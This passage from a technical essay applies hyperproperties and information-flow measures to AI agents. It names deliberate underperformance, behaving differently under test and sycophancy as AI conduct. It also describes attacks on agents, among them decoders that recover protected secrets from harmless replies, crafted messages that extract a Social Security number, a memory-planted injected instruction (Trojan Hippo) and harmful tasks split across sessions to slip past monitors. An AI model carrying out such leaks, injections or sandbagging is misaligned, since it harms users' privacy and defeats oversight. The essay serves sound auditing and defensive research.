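| Version | Offer if the busy slot holds an ordinary meeting | Offer if it holds an interview | Observational determinism | Generalized noninterference |
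|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 10 or 11 | 10 or 11 | Fails | Holds |
| Always offers slot 10 | 10 | 10 | Holds | Holds |
| Chooses by the reason | 10 | 11 | Fails | Fails |

If the assistant chooses the slot by coin flip, a recipient offered slot 11 learns nothing about the appointment, because either kind could have led to that offer. If the programmer replaces the coin flip with a rule that chooses the slot by the kind of appointment, the assistant still makes only offers that the design allowed, but an offer of slot 11 now reveals that the appointment is an interview. The two remaining runs are traces A and B. The original coin-flip design already violated observational determinism.

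A leak of this kind can arise without anyone writing such a rule. Imagine an assistant that offers slot 10 with a probability of 51 percent if the busy slot holds an ordinary meeting and 49 percent if it holds an interview, and otherwise offers slot 11. One offer reveals almost nothing about which type of event it is. If an operator sets the assistant to always give its most likely reply, each offer reveals the type exactly. An attacker may be able to cause a leak without any change to the program, since Clarkson and colleagues warn that a program which chooses among 0, 1 and the secret can leak the secret if the attacker can influence the choice.

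A requirement survives every refinement exactly when every subset of a compliant system also complies. Clarkson and Schneider show that the class of such requirements is larger than hypersafety. It includes guaranteed service, because removing runs cannot leave a request unanswered in the runs that remain. It excludes the limit on mean response time, because removing the quick runs raises the mean.

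A designer can either require observational determinism and give up random choices that the observer can see, or allow those choices under generalized noninterference and recheck the system after every change that might remove some of its behaviours, including a change of settings.

### Is the concept too broad?

Every requirement on a system's set of traces is a hyperproperty by definition, so the term may seem uninformative. Even "never delete the backup" becomes one through its lift. Clarkson and Schneider accept this breadth and argue that adding another level of sets would gain nothing. A policy defined as a set of hyperproperties would still have to accept or reject each system, and the set of accepted systems is itself a hyperproperty. They also express rules about several systems as hyperproperties of a single system. For example, the rule that a group of programs must do the same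 job with different code becomes a hyperproperty of one system that runs all of them together.

An auditor who learns only that a requirement is a hyperproperty does not know what evidence to collect. It is more useful for her to know how many runs it takes to show a violation and how the requirement quantifies over runs. If the requirement is 1-safety, she can examine each log separately and then discard it. If it is 2-safety, she has to keep the logs and compare them in pairs, and a thousand logs make 499,500 pairs. For 3-safety, the same logs make about 166 million groups of three. Most of these comparisons will be useless because the runs have to match in some relevant respect, such as having the same public input. If the requirement is hyperliveness, no number of logs can prove a violation, so she needs access to the program or has to rely on statistical evidence.

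Classifying a security requirement as confidentiality, integrity or availability does not determine how many runs are needed to show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider point out that availability includes both a limit on the longest response time, which one log can refute, and a limit on the mean response time over all runs, which no set of logs can refute. Confidentiality also varies, since two logs can refute observational determinism but no number of logs can refute generalized noninterference.

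## Gradual leakage, measured in bits and probabilities

Suppose a scheduling assistant has access to a hidden yes-or-no fact about its user, such as whether she is looking for another job. When somebody asks for a meeting, the assistant offers a morning slot with probability 0.6 if the fact is true and 0.4 if it is false, and otherwise offers an afternoon slot. One offer is weak evidence, but someone who collects enough offers can become almost certain whether the fact is true.

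Yes-or-no requirements are poorly suited to this assistant. Observational determinism is too strict, because it rejects even a fair coin toss. Generalized noninterference and the similar secrecy requirement in *Verifying Hyperliveness* by Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) accept the assistant, because both offers are possible whatever the secret is.

Probabilistic noninterference, which requires the distribution of replies to be independent of the secret, rightly rejects it. But it also rejects both an assistant whose probabilities are 0.501 and 0.499 and one that always offers a morning if the fact is true and never otherwise, without distinguishing between them. Few agents will satisfy it exactly, because a language model computes the probability of each next word from all the text it has been given, and changing a secret in that text will usually shift the probabilities a little.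 A practical requirement therefore has to limit how much leaks. Ahmadian and Torfah argue for such limits in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026).

### Leakage as lost uncertainty

Quantitative information flow is the study of how much an observer learns about a secret from a system's public output. Its usual definition is

leakage = uncertainty before the output − uncertainty after the output

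The result depends on how one measures uncertainty. Shannon entropy measures it in bits. For a secret X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = the sum over all x of p(x) · log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among four equally likely values has two. To find the uncertainty that remains after an observer sees the output, we compute the secret's entropy given each possible output and average the results, weighting each by the probability of that output.

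Min-entropy measures the uncertainty of an observer who gets a single guess. Let V be the probability that her best guess is right. The min-entropy is log₂(1/V), and the leakage is

log₂( V after the output / V before the output )

One bit of min-entropy leakage therefore means that the output doubles her chance of guessing the secret.

In *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties*, Yasuoka and Terauchi (2012) compare these measures on two small programs. The secret is a code that is equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11. They also compute guessing entropy, the average number of guesses an observer needs to find the code.

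| Program | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | Guesses saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports whether the code is 01 | 0.81 bits | 1 bit | 0.75 |
| Prints the code | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.5 |

The program in the top row answers "yes" a quarter of the time, which leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise it answers "no", which leaves three possible codes, or log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is about 1.19 bits, so about 0.81 of the original two bits have leaked. An observer's chance of guessing the code in one try rises from 1/4 to 1/2, since she is certain after a "yes" and has a one-in-three chance after a "no".

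With larger secrets, the measures can differ widely. If there are 1,024 equally likely codes, the same check leaks only about 0.011 bits of Shannon entropy, because the answer is almost always "no". The min-entropy leakage is still one bit, since the chance of guessing the code doubles from 1/1,024 to 2/1,024.

Shannon entropy can also make a weak secret look strong. Suppose a password is "123456" half the time and a random string of 1,000 bits the other half. Its entropy is about 501 bits, yet a single guess succeeds half the time. Ahmadian and Torfah point out that people choose a few passwords far more often than the rest, so the chance of one correct guess is a natural measure of risk for log-in systems. They also describe a more general measure that scores each guess. It could, for example, give partial credit for getting three digits of a four-digit code right.

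### Why refuting a limit of q bits takes 2^q + 1 runs

A limit on leakage is a hyperproperty, and for deterministic systems we can work out how many runs it takes to show a violation. Suppose the public input is fixed and there are N equally likely secrets. The system produces m different public outputs, and n(y) of the secrets lead to output y.

1. Before seeing an output, the observer guesses the secret with probability 1/N.
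2. Output y appears with probability n(y)/N. She then picks one of the n(y) secrets that lead to it and is right with probability 1/n(y).
3. Output y therefore contributes n(y)/N · 1/n(y) = 1/N to her overall chance of success.
4. Adding this up over all m outputs gives m/N.
5. Her chance has grown by a factor of m, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂ m bits.

The requirement "at most q bits leak" thus allows at most 2^q different outputs for the same public input. To prove a violation, an auditor needs 2^q + 1 runs with the same public input and public outputs that all differ. This evidence is conclusive because further runs cannot remove any of those outputs. With only 2^q runs, she could not rule out a compliant system that produces exactly those outputs. For any whole number q, the requirement is therefore (2^q + 1)-safety. When q is zero, a proof of violation takes two runs, and the requirement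 is noninterference.

The number of runs needed to refute a leakage limit roughly doubles with each bit the limit allows. A limit of three bits takes nine runs, ten bits takes 1,025, and 20 bits takes more than a million. Yasuoka and Terauchi classify the requirement as k-safety when the limit is fixed. If the limit can be any number, the requirement is still hypersafety, but no single k is large enough for every limit.

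None of this holds for limits stated in Shannon entropy, which Yasuoka and Terauchi prove to be hyperliveness. Suppose a policy allows half a bit of leakage. With four possible codes, the program that checks for code 01 leaks 0.81 bits and breaks the policy. But an auditor who has logged all four codes cannot conclude that the program breaks it, because there might be another 1,020 possible codes for which the program answers "no", and the leakage would then be only about 0.011 bits. This argument assumes that the range of possible secrets is not fixed in advance.

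The derivation also doesn't carry over directly to agents that sample their replies. An assistant that chooses between two slots by tossing a fair coin can produce two different outputs, yet it leaks nothing. Counting outputs still gives an upper limit, because one reply chosen from m possible replies can leak at most log₂ m bits of min-entropy when the secrets are equally likely. An observer learns nothing by repeating a request to a deterministic system, since the answer is always the same, but an agent that samples a new reply each time can give the observer more evidence with every repetition.

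### From a slight tendency to near certainty

Return to the assistant that offers a morning slot with probability 0.6 or 0.4, and suppose the hidden fact is equally likely to be true or false. The observer starts with one bit of uncertainty. After a morning offer, she gives the fact a probability of 0.6, which leaves

0.6 · log₂(1/0.6) + 0.4 · log₂(1/0.4) ≈ 0.97 bits

An afternoon offer leaves the same amount of uncertainty, so one reply carries about 0.03 bits of Shannon information. Measured by min-entropy, the leakage is log₂(0.6/0.5), or about 0.26 bits. Anyone who sees only one reply can guess the fact correctly at most 60 percent of the time.

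Each further morning offer multiplies the odds that the fact is true by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each afternoon offer divides them by 1.5. One morning offer and one afternoon offer cancel out, so the observer only needs to know which kind of offer she has seen more often and by how many, and her best guess is a majority vote.

| Independent replies | Majority vote is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
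| 25 | 85% |
| 65 | 95% |
| 101 | 98% |

Of 65 replies, an average of 39 indicate the correct answer, with a standard deviation of about 4. The majority is wrong only if fewer than 33 do, which happens about one time in 20. An observer who can choose when to stop needs fewer replies on average. If she waits until one kind of offer leads by eight, she is right about 96 percent of the time, after an average of about 37 replies.

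Adding up the leakage from each reply doesn't give the total. Sixty-five replies at 0.03 bits each would come to almost two bits, but the fact contains only one, and later replies largely repeat what the observer already knows. The sum is still an upper limit when the assistant samples each reply independently.

Collecting more replies helps the observer because the assistant chooses each offer independently. If it stored its first offer and repeated it to everyone, she would never do better than 60 percent. The fact must also stay the same while she collects replies, and she must know which offer it makes more likely.

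Even if the log of one long run contained all 65 offers, it would not show a violation. Suppose the log contains 39 morning offers and 26 afternoon offers. An assistant that offers mornings 60 percent of the time regardless of the secret leaks nothing, yet it produces such a log as often as the leaky assistant does when the fact is true. Even an assistant that chooses by tossing a fair coin offers 39 or more mornings about 7 percent of the time. To detect the leak, a reviewer has to know how often the assistant would offer mornings if the fact were false. She can estimate this from other runs, and Ahmadian and Torfah analyse how many samples such estimates need.

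### Ordinary replies from eight models

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested eight commercial language models for this kind of leakage. They gave each model a random secret number and told it never to reveal, hint at or encode the number. They then sent harmless requests, such as asking for a list of 20 random numbers, and tried to recover the secret from the replies.

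As a check, Fairoze and colleagues also asked for the secret directly, and the models refused all 160 requests. To read the secret from the harmless replies, they gave the same model many secrets of their own choosing, collected its replies, and trained a small language model, the decoder, to predict the secret from the reply. They then tested the decoder on replies it had not seen.

| Length of secret | Best results | Chance |
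|---|---|---|
| Two digits | Every secret recovered from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| Four digits | 82% of secrets recovered from Claude Opus 4.6, 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| Eight digits | 41% of individual digits recovered from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |

For two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, recovery of the whole secret stayed at chance from four digits on. But with eight-digit secrets, the best decoders found the first digit more than 30 percent of the time for every model except GPT-5.4 nano.

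Fairoze and colleagues also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the secret remained after the decoder's predictions. A two-digit secret starts with log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.54 bits remained, so about 6.1 bits had leaked. For Claude Opus 4.6, 2.06 bits remained even though the best decoder identified every secret, since a decoder can rank the right answer first without giving it a high probability.

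Their proposed explanation is that a model protecting the number 42 tends to avoid writing it, even in a list of random numbers. A list of 20 leaves out most two-digit numbers anyway, but over hundreds of numbers the absence of 42 becomes noticeable. In the most successful attack on four-digit secrets, each request was for 100 numbers, so even one reply contained many small pieces of evidence.

Several of their tests support this explanation. When they placed other numbers next to the secret, the decoder recovered only the protected one. Stronger instructions to keep the secret could also make it easier to find. A decoder reading replies from Claude Opus 4.6 got 64 percent of digits right when the model was given a long, formal confidentiality policy and 5 percent when it was given a one-line request. Guessing would get 10 percent. Across the eight models, those that avoided their secret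 more tended to leak more, though this pattern comes mainly from the gap between the models that leaked and those that barely did. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided its secret less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked more.

Avoidance cannot be the only channel. In a separate test, Fairoze and colleagues used 178 prompts from real users and a secret of one digit. They deleted every digit from the replies before giving them to the decoder, which still identified the secret 61 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, against 10 percent by chance. For GPT-5.4, the decoder could identify the secret 41 percent of the time from the length of the reply alone. When they retrained the decoders with the secrets shuffled at random, accuracy fell to chance, so the training method did not create the signal.

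These results depend on assumptions about the adversary and the secret. The adversary knows which model the target uses and can query that model freely. She also knows the secret's length, and the target's instructions identify the secret as something to protect. The secrets were random numbers, while real ones often follow patterns that could make them easier or harder to recover.

The headline figures are also the best results over many prompts and decoders. For two-digit secrets, requests for structured lists of numbers leaked most, and open-ended writing tasks leaked nothing detectable. The 82 percent figure required a sequence of requests that each built on the digits already recovered, while fixed requests reached 44 percent. Fairoze and colleagues estimate that preparing the longer attack costs about $5,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, but an adversary would pay this only once and could then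 use the decoder against anyone whose assistant runs on that model. They collected the main results in April 2026, so the rates describe the models of that time.

It is less clear whether better models leak more, as Fairoze and colleagues suggest. In OLMo, an open model, leakage increased over the course of training after the initial stage. Across the eight commercial models, however, general ability correlated with less varied numbers, but the correlation loses statistical significance if either of two models is left out. Fairoze and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

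### Facts in a user's memory file

The same study tested a more realistic secret, the facts about users that many assistants store and add to the model's input. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections from one user's stored facts and had it write routine texts such as emails. They then trained a classifier to tell from the text whether a given fact had been in the input. For comparison, they asked another language model to read each text and look for the fact.

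They measured success as advantage, the share of present facts that a method flags minus the share of absent facts that it flags by mistake. The classifier flagged about 64 percent of present facts and 32 percent of absent ones, so it was far from reliable. Its advantage was 0.319, compared with 0.058 for the model that read the text. Someone who sees one offer from the 60–40 assistant has an advantage of 0.2. When the classifier was adjusted to raise as few false alarms as the text-reading model, it found 14 percent of present facts and the text-reading model found 8 percent.

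In one email about productivity at work, the assistant mentioned that the user had taken four days of leave to attend court, and both methods detected that fact. Only the classifier detected that the user had read two books about adoption, a fact that was in the input but not in the email. These results cover 15 facts about one user. They show whether a particular fact was present, but do not show what an unknown fact says.

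Fairoze and colleagues also report that an adversary can extract an entire Social Security number from a personal assistant by sending it crafted messages, even though the assistant refuses to disclose the number when asked.

### Disclosures that come early

In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) found that longer interactions between several AI agents working together on a task did not reveal steadily more, although this might be expected if small leaks add up. They ran 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law, each in two versions that differed only in one protected value. They recorded when the agents first disclosed a protected value in their messages, final answers, visible reasoning or documents.

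Ogundoyin and Ikram counted 311 first disclosures over 20 turns in 970 runs. Nineteen came in the first turn and 188 in the next two, or about 94 a turn. The rate then fell to about eight a turn in turns four and five. It was about four a turn in turns six to ten and about seven a turn in the last ten. They conclude that there was no sustained accumulation, although disclosures did not stop.

The script that drove the conversations explains much of this pattern. Agents disclosed the value in 26 percent of turns that asked them to confirm information, but in less than 3 percent of turns of any other type. About 85 percent of first disclosures came in response to confirmation requests, so the timing of disclosure depends heavily on when the script made those requests.

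These findings do not contradict the study by Fairoze and colleagues, because explicit disclosure and statistical dependence are different measurements. An explicit disclosure occurs within one run, when a protected value appears in the text, word for word or paraphrased, and a reader can point to it. Ogundoyin and Ikram detected these disclosures by matching text and asking a language model to judge unclear cases. Repeating a value the agent has already disclosed doesn't count as a new disclosure, so the count of first disclosures tends to level off.

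Replies depend statistically on a secret if their probabilities change with the secret. This can happen without explicit disclosure, and Fairoze and colleagues used such replies to recover numbers that the models never revealed. The program that always prints 7 seems to disclose the secret when the secret happens to be 7, but its output does not depend on the secret. An observer can keep learning from dependent replies until she is certain of the secret, even if no reply states it.

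Ogundoyin and Ikram also tested whether a language model could work out a protected value from text that did not contain it, including text combined from two agents or two channels. They confirmed no such recoveries in about 179,000 cases. This test would catch clues that a reader can interpret, but not necessarily the patterns in length, style and number choice that a trained decoder uses.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also tested whether an agent's behavior depended on the protected value. Using 244 pairs of runs that differed only in that value and contained no detected disclosure, they trained a classifier to tell the original run from the altered one based on 33 features, such as the number of tool calls. It was right 50.2 percent of the time after one turn, 56.6 percent after five and 50.0 percent after 20. They do not attribute the rise at five turns to the protected value, because they always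 generated the original run first, and the order might explain the difference.

The return to 50 percent is weak evidence that the agents' behaviour was independent of the secrets. The values labelled "original" and "altered" differ from pair to pair. The original salary might be 63,000 in one pair and 75,000 in another, so even if each value influenced the agents, the classifier would have no consistent pattern to learn across pairs. Fairoze and colleagues avoided this problem by training their decoders on the values themselves, with many replies. Ogundoyin and Ikram mostly used one model at its most predictable setting, and note that a definitive test would need a random order or repeated runs of each scenario.

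### Clues in a conversation

*Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) calls leakage implicit if a reader can infer a protected fact from a conversation with high confidence although the agent never states it. Such leaks can be found without statistics. In one of the paper's conversations, an agent representing a hospital mentioned that a patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the other party correctly inferred that the patient had depression.

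Das and colleagues tested such agents against an adversary, a second language model that posed as an insurance employee checking a claim. It had up to 100 turns to find out a patient's mental health condition. To measure the adversary's confidence, they had it predict the condition 20 times from altered versions of the conversation. A guess counted if at least 90 percent of the predictions agreed. An adversary that planned several steps ahead found the right condition in 70 percent of conversations, compared with 60 percent for one that planned only its next message.

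An adaptive adversary can also change when leaks occur. In a separate test, an agent had to arrange a job interview without revealing confidential meetings in the candidate's calendar. With the adversary that planned ahead, the estimated chance of explicit disclosure per turn peaked after about 10 to 20 turns, as the adversary worked toward more revealing questions. When Das and colleagues replaced the adversaries with ordinary users, the agents finished their tasks in two to five turns without disclosing anything protected.

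The success rates for mental health are hard to interpret because depression is common, and an adversary that often guesses it will sometimes be right even if the agent leaked nothing. For every patient who had no mental health condition, the adversary wrongly predicted one, often after a general discussion of depression or anxiety. The adversary could also learn something without reaching a correct guess. In some of the conversations where it failed to identify the condition, the probability it gave to the true condition rose by as much as 0.9 at some turns, although the average change was mostly negative. To separate what the agent revealed from what the adversary assumed, an auditor would have to repeat the conversations with only the patient's condition changed and compare the guesses.

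## Which harms by AI agents are hyperproperties

Someone who reads one conversation can see that a hospital's agent named a patient's antidepressant. She cannot see that an assistant's lists of random numbers avoid a secret code, because she would need to know which numbers it lists when the code is different. Both are leaks, but they take different evidence to prove. Three questions, asked in order, sort harms by the evidence they need:

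1. Could a judge who knows the policy and the facts of the world decide from this trace alone?
2. If not, would it be enough to join the agent's sessions into one longer trace?
3. If not, which other runs, real or hypothetical, does the judge have to compare, and how many?

The judge is an imaginary reviewer who notices everything in the trace and knows facts such as the user's password, the owner of each file and the address of each customer. She does not know how the agent would have behaved with different inputs, because that would amount to having seen other runs. If even she cannot decide, the trace lacks the evidence, and a more careful reviewer would not help.

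The questions apply to requirements rather than incidents, because one incident can violate several requirements. Suppose an agent rejects a qualified loan applicant because of her religion. From that trace, the judge can tell that the agent violated "approve everyone who meets the criteria", but not whether it violated "religion must not affect the decision", since the agent might have rejected an identical applicant of any religion.

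### What one trace can show

To decide whether an agent sent a password to an outsider, the judge needs only the message, the recipient and the password. To decide whether it deleted data without permission, she needs the deletion command and the user's instructions. Checking a limit on how much the agent may disclose in one run takes more work, because she has to add up the disclosures, but they are all in the trace.

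Agents can exceed such a limit without taking any step that looks wrong. Pandey and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-30B 60 times on a calendar task that capped total disclosure. The model exceeded the cap in 22 runs, although every action passed a check when evaluated on its own. Another model, Gemma-4, stayed within the cap in all 60 runs.

### What a joined record can show

Sabelfeld and Sands's example of the credit card number also applies to agents. If an assistant is allowed to reveal four digits per session, four sessions can reveal the whole number. If each session counts as a separate trace, it takes four traces to show a violation of the rule "never reveal the whole number to one person", much as with the secret shares in Clarkson and Schneider's example. If the sessions form one long trace, the same rule is an ordinary safety property.

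Pieces of private information can also accumulate in the agent's own memory. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session she mentions the code of the programme she booked, and in a later one she comes across a public directory that lists the code as counselling at a named clinic. No single session links her to counselling, but together they show where and when she will attend. The agent might then mention this while writing a packing list.

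Yang and colleagues built 288 synthetic cases of this kind and tested six memory systems, with the same language model writing the final answer. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers linked the user to the service, the place and the date. The disclosure rate was 6 to 14 percent, depending on the memory system, and 23 percent when the model received the complete history. The task never required the information, and the model had instructions not to volunteer private facts.

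When the agent states the whole fact, the judge can see the disclosure in the final session alone. She could not have objected to any earlier session, because a date or a code is harmless by itself and the later records did not yet exist. She can therefore check a rule about what a message may state against one session, but she needs the joined record to check a rule about which combinations of facts the memory may contain. Searching that record for sensitive words isn't enough, because when Yang and colleagues removed the clues that connected the sessions, the model's disclosures could change even though the service, place and date all remained visible.

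Sometimes a reviewer who sees one task at a time could catch each inappropriate disclosure but would not know how much the model had already disclosed about the user. *It Takes Two* (2026) tracks this total as the share of a user's personal attributes that a model has inappropriately disclosed at least once as it completes more tasks. For a small open model without extra training, the share reached about 26 percent after 48 tasks.

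A harmful task that someone splits across sessions has the same structure, since each session may look like ordinary work. If the person also uses several accounts, the joined record has to cover all of them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) therefore calls for monitors that consider groups of users instead of isolated transcripts.

### What only a comparison can show

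Many other requirements have the form "A must not affect B". A trace contains one value of A and one value of B, and joining sessions helps only if A happened to change between them. Otherwise, the judge needs a run in which A is different and everything else is the same.

For an assistant whose replies may depend on a secret, A is the secret and B is the reply. The two runs must have the same request and the same permitted information, as the scheduling assistant's traces A and B do.

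Leakage between customers of one service is similar, except that the secret belongs to somebody else. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, classifies it as a harm that only two runs can prove, but whether two runs are needed depends on what the reviewer knows. Xu's reviewers see only a customer's request and the reply. They would notice if a customer asked for his delivery address and got "O+", a blood type, but not if he got another customer's address. The judge knows everyone's address, so she would recognise the other customer's address from that one trace. She needs to compare runs only when the reply depends on another customer's data without containing it, or when she wants to know whether a matching value came from the other customer's record or is a coincidence.

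Xu also shows how to make the comparison. Servers save work by storing partial results and looking them up by a short code computed from the prompt. Xu used a real server's function for computing these codes to construct a collision, in which different prompts get the same code, so that one customer's request could reach a result stored for another. Xu kept the faulty software and the request the same in both runs and changed only whose data occupied the shared place in storage.

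For untrusted text, such as a web page that an agent reads, the comparison has to allow for legitimate influence. An agent that summarises a document should be affected by what the document contains, but a sentence in the document should not make it send an email. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, define the requirement by choosing a forbidden event and comparing its probability under two texts that contain the same permitted information:

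| Pr(forbidden event, given the attacker's text) − Pr(forbidden event, given harmless text) | ≤ ε

The requirement holds if the difference is at most ε for every attacker the definition allows. The harmless text is needed because an agent might sometimes take the forbidden action without encouragement.

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. In Xu's definition, a user expresses an opinion about a claim that is either true or false, and a model gives a verdict on the claim. An honest model's verdict matches the truth, whereas a sycophantic model's matches the user's opinion. If the user is right, both models give the same answer. The judge therefore needs a second run with the same claim and the opposite opinion, in which the honest model contradicts the user and the sycophantic one changes its verdict. If the user is wrong and the model agrees, a single trace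 shows a mistake, but a model that sincerely held the same false belief would have produced the same trace.

Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision about a person stay the same if a protected attribute, such as religion or sex, were different and nothing else changed. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) measures violations with pairs of queries that differ only in such an attribute. It calculates how much the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" differ between the two queries. This can reveal a gap that the answers would hide. For example, a model that approves one applicant with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.8 will approve both most of the time. But the probabilities depend on the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. If the model samples its reasoning, another attempt may produce a different gap.

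A difference between a model's responses to two such queries does not always come from the attribute, because language models also react to changes of wording that preserve the meaning. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that many bias tests rest on the unstated assumption that the attribute causes the difference, and it uses paraphrases as a baseline instead. If a model changes its decision as often when someone rephrases the application as when someone changes the applicant's religion, the changed decisions are poor evidence of religious bias.

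Two further harms concern tests. An agent deliberately underperforms when it does worse on a task than it would without a reason to do badly. In a single trace, this looks the same as a lack of ability. An agent behaves differently under test when it acts differently in two runs of the same task that differ only in whether there are signs of a test. Xu lists both among the requirements that relate two runs, but experiments only with leakage and sycophancy and acknowledges that the test-related cases "remain analogies".

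### Real runs, hypothetical runs, and how many

An applicant has one religion when she applies, so someone has to create the run in which she has another. An auditor who can rerun the agent with altered inputs can create as many comparison runs as she has time for, but never all of them. *PACE* (2026) says that the security of an agent's tools depends on all the behaviours they produce in every possible context, which no audit can list. If the agent has no randomness, one pair of runs that differ in a way they shouldn't proves a violation. However many pairs match, a violation is still possible in contexts the auditor hasn't tested.

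If the agent samples its replies, a pair of runs may differ by chance. Xu proves that when the same replies are possible with either secret, no finite number of runs can establish with certainty that the replies depend on the secret. The judge has to estimate probabilities, and the number of runs she needs for a given reliability grows as 1/ε², where ε is the difference in probability she wants to detect. Detecting a difference of one percentage point takes about 100 times as many runs as detecting one of ten points.

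### What takes a population of runs

No single run or pair of runs can show that an agent has exceeded a limit on its error rate. If the policy allows errors in one percent of runs, an agent can make errors in both runs of a pair and still comply. Clarkson and Schneider's examples of service agreements include a similar limit, on the percentage of requests that a system serves within a set time. For both limits, as for their limit on mean response time, a large sample of runs can be evidence of a violation but not proof.

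Decisions can also be biased on average when no single one looks wrong. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often in a test on loan applications. Over the test's 2,500 inputs, that is about 92 decisions. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but someone who read a few dozen decisions would not notice it.

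An unbiased average and equal treatment of individuals are separate requirements, even though auditors can test both with pairs of applications. An agent that favours one religion in half of all cases and disfavours it by the same amount in the other half has an average gap of zero, yet it treats many applicants unfairly. Conversely, an agent that ignores religion but considers income can approve two religious groups at different rates if their incomes differ. The average over a population may also change over time. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) considers agents whose past decisions alter the data they learn from, because people react to those decisions. It also notes that most work on monitoring running systems cannot handle statistical requirements such as fairness.

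### The harms in one table

For harms that require a comparison, the table gives the witness for a deterministic agent. If an agent samples its replies, testing for these harms requires many runs of each kind and yields statistical evidence rather than proof.

| Harm | What defines it | Witness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a password | A message gives the password to someone who may not have it | The run up to that message | One trace |
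| Deleting data | The agent deletes something without permission | The run up to the deletion | One trace |
| Exceeding a disclosure limit within a run | The total disclosed passes the limit | The run up to the disclosure that passes it | One trace |
| Revealing a secret in pieces over several sessions | One person receives all the pieces | The sessions that contain the pieces | Joined record |
| A harmful task divided among sessions | The steps together complete a forbidden task | The sessions that contain the steps | Joined record |
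| Replies that depend on a secret | The reply changes with the secret | Two runs with different secrets | Comparison |
| Leakage between customers | One customer's reply changes with another's data | Two runs with different data for the other customer | Comparison |
| Untrusted text that changes actions | The text affects an action that it has no authority over | Two runs, with the text and with a harmless substitute | Comparison |
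| Sycophancy | The verdict changes with the user's opinion | Two runs with opposite opinions | Comparison |
| Unequal treatment | The decision changes with a protected attribute | Two runs for otherwise identical applicants | Comparison |
| Deliberate underperformance | The result is worse when there is a reason to do badly | Two runs, with and without the reason | Comparison |
| Behaviour that differs under test | Conduct changes with signs of a test | Two runs, with and without the signs | Comparison |
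| Excessive error rate | Too large a share of all runs go wrong | No finite set; a large sample is evidence | Population |
| Biased average | Average results differ between groups by more than the policy allows | No finite set; a large sample is evidence | Population |

### Gradual leakage belongs to three classes

The term "gradual leakage" covers several of these rows. Suppose an assistant holds the four-digit code 4827, and an outsider ends up knowing it.

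In one version, the outsider gets one digit from the assistant in each of four replies in a single conversation. A judge can put the digits together from that trace. In another, he gets each digit in a separate session. The judge then needs the combined record of all four sessions and some way to tell that the same person received all four digits.

In the remaining version, the assistant never reveals a digit, but the numbers it writes in ordinary replies depend slightly on the code, as in the experiments by Fairoze and colleagues. Joining the sessions does not expose this dependence, because the code was 4827 in all of them. The adversary in those experiments can compare the replies with other runs that use codes she chose, but she does those runs in her own account, where only the model's provider could notice them. She can therefore learn the code from a set of messages even if the assistant's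 owner reads every one and finds nothing wrong.

Keeping a running total of what the assistant has disclosed can stop the leak within one conversation. To stop a leak spread over several sessions, the total has to carry over between sessions with the same recipient. Neither total would increase in the last version, because the assistant discloses nothing that could be added to it.

### Where a trace begins and ends

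Some of these classifications depend on what counts as one trace. If each tool call were its own trace, it would take several traces to show that an agent had broken a disclosure limit within a run. If a trace covers a year of sessions, a single trace can show that the agent revealed a secret in pieces across them. The classification of a limit on the error rate also depends on whether the limit applies to the errors the agent has made or to its tendency to make them. "The agent made errors in more than one percent of last month's tasks" is a fact about the combined record for that month, while "The agent's error rate is above one percent" also concerns tasks it has not yet received.

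When an agent's memory persists between sessions, there is reason to start the trace early. *PerMIT* (2026) describes an attack called Trojan Hippo, in which an untrusted tool result plants an instruction in an agent's memory that stays inactive until a later session. In a trace of the later session alone, the agent appears to follow its own notes. A trace that begins when the memory was still empty shows where the instruction came from. If several users share the memory, the trace must also include their sessions.

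A long enough trace might make all comparison runs unnecessary, since it may already contain the pair of decisions that the judge needs. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, 2025) proposes monitors that watch one long sequence of decisions and raise an alarm when two similar inputs have led to dissimilar outputs. For example, if two applicants who differ only in religion apply in March and June, and the agent approves one and rejects the other, the record for the year contains both decisions.

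Such a pair proves that the agent broke the rule "treat similar applicants in this record similarly", which is a trace property of the long record, but it does not prove that religion made the difference. The agent may have adopted stricter criteria in April, or it may decide borderline cases at random. The pair proves that religion mattered only if we also know that the agent treats every application afresh, without memory, randomness or reference to the date. A longer record does not remove the need for this knowledge, because the proof that no trace property expresses noninterference covers records of any length. In Xu's experiments, reviewers who saw single transcripts performed at chance at every length tested, from 2 to 64 turns.

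### Is the harm the dependence or its consequence?

Pandey and colleagues reproduced the scheduling assistant in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. They note that the change from slot 10 to slot 11 could be a harmless tie-break, a deliberate signal or the effect of an injected instruction. All three violate their rule about purpose, because it forbids the dependence whatever its cause. One could object that a tie-break hurts nobody if the recipients never notice it, and that the real harm is a colleague finding out about the interview.

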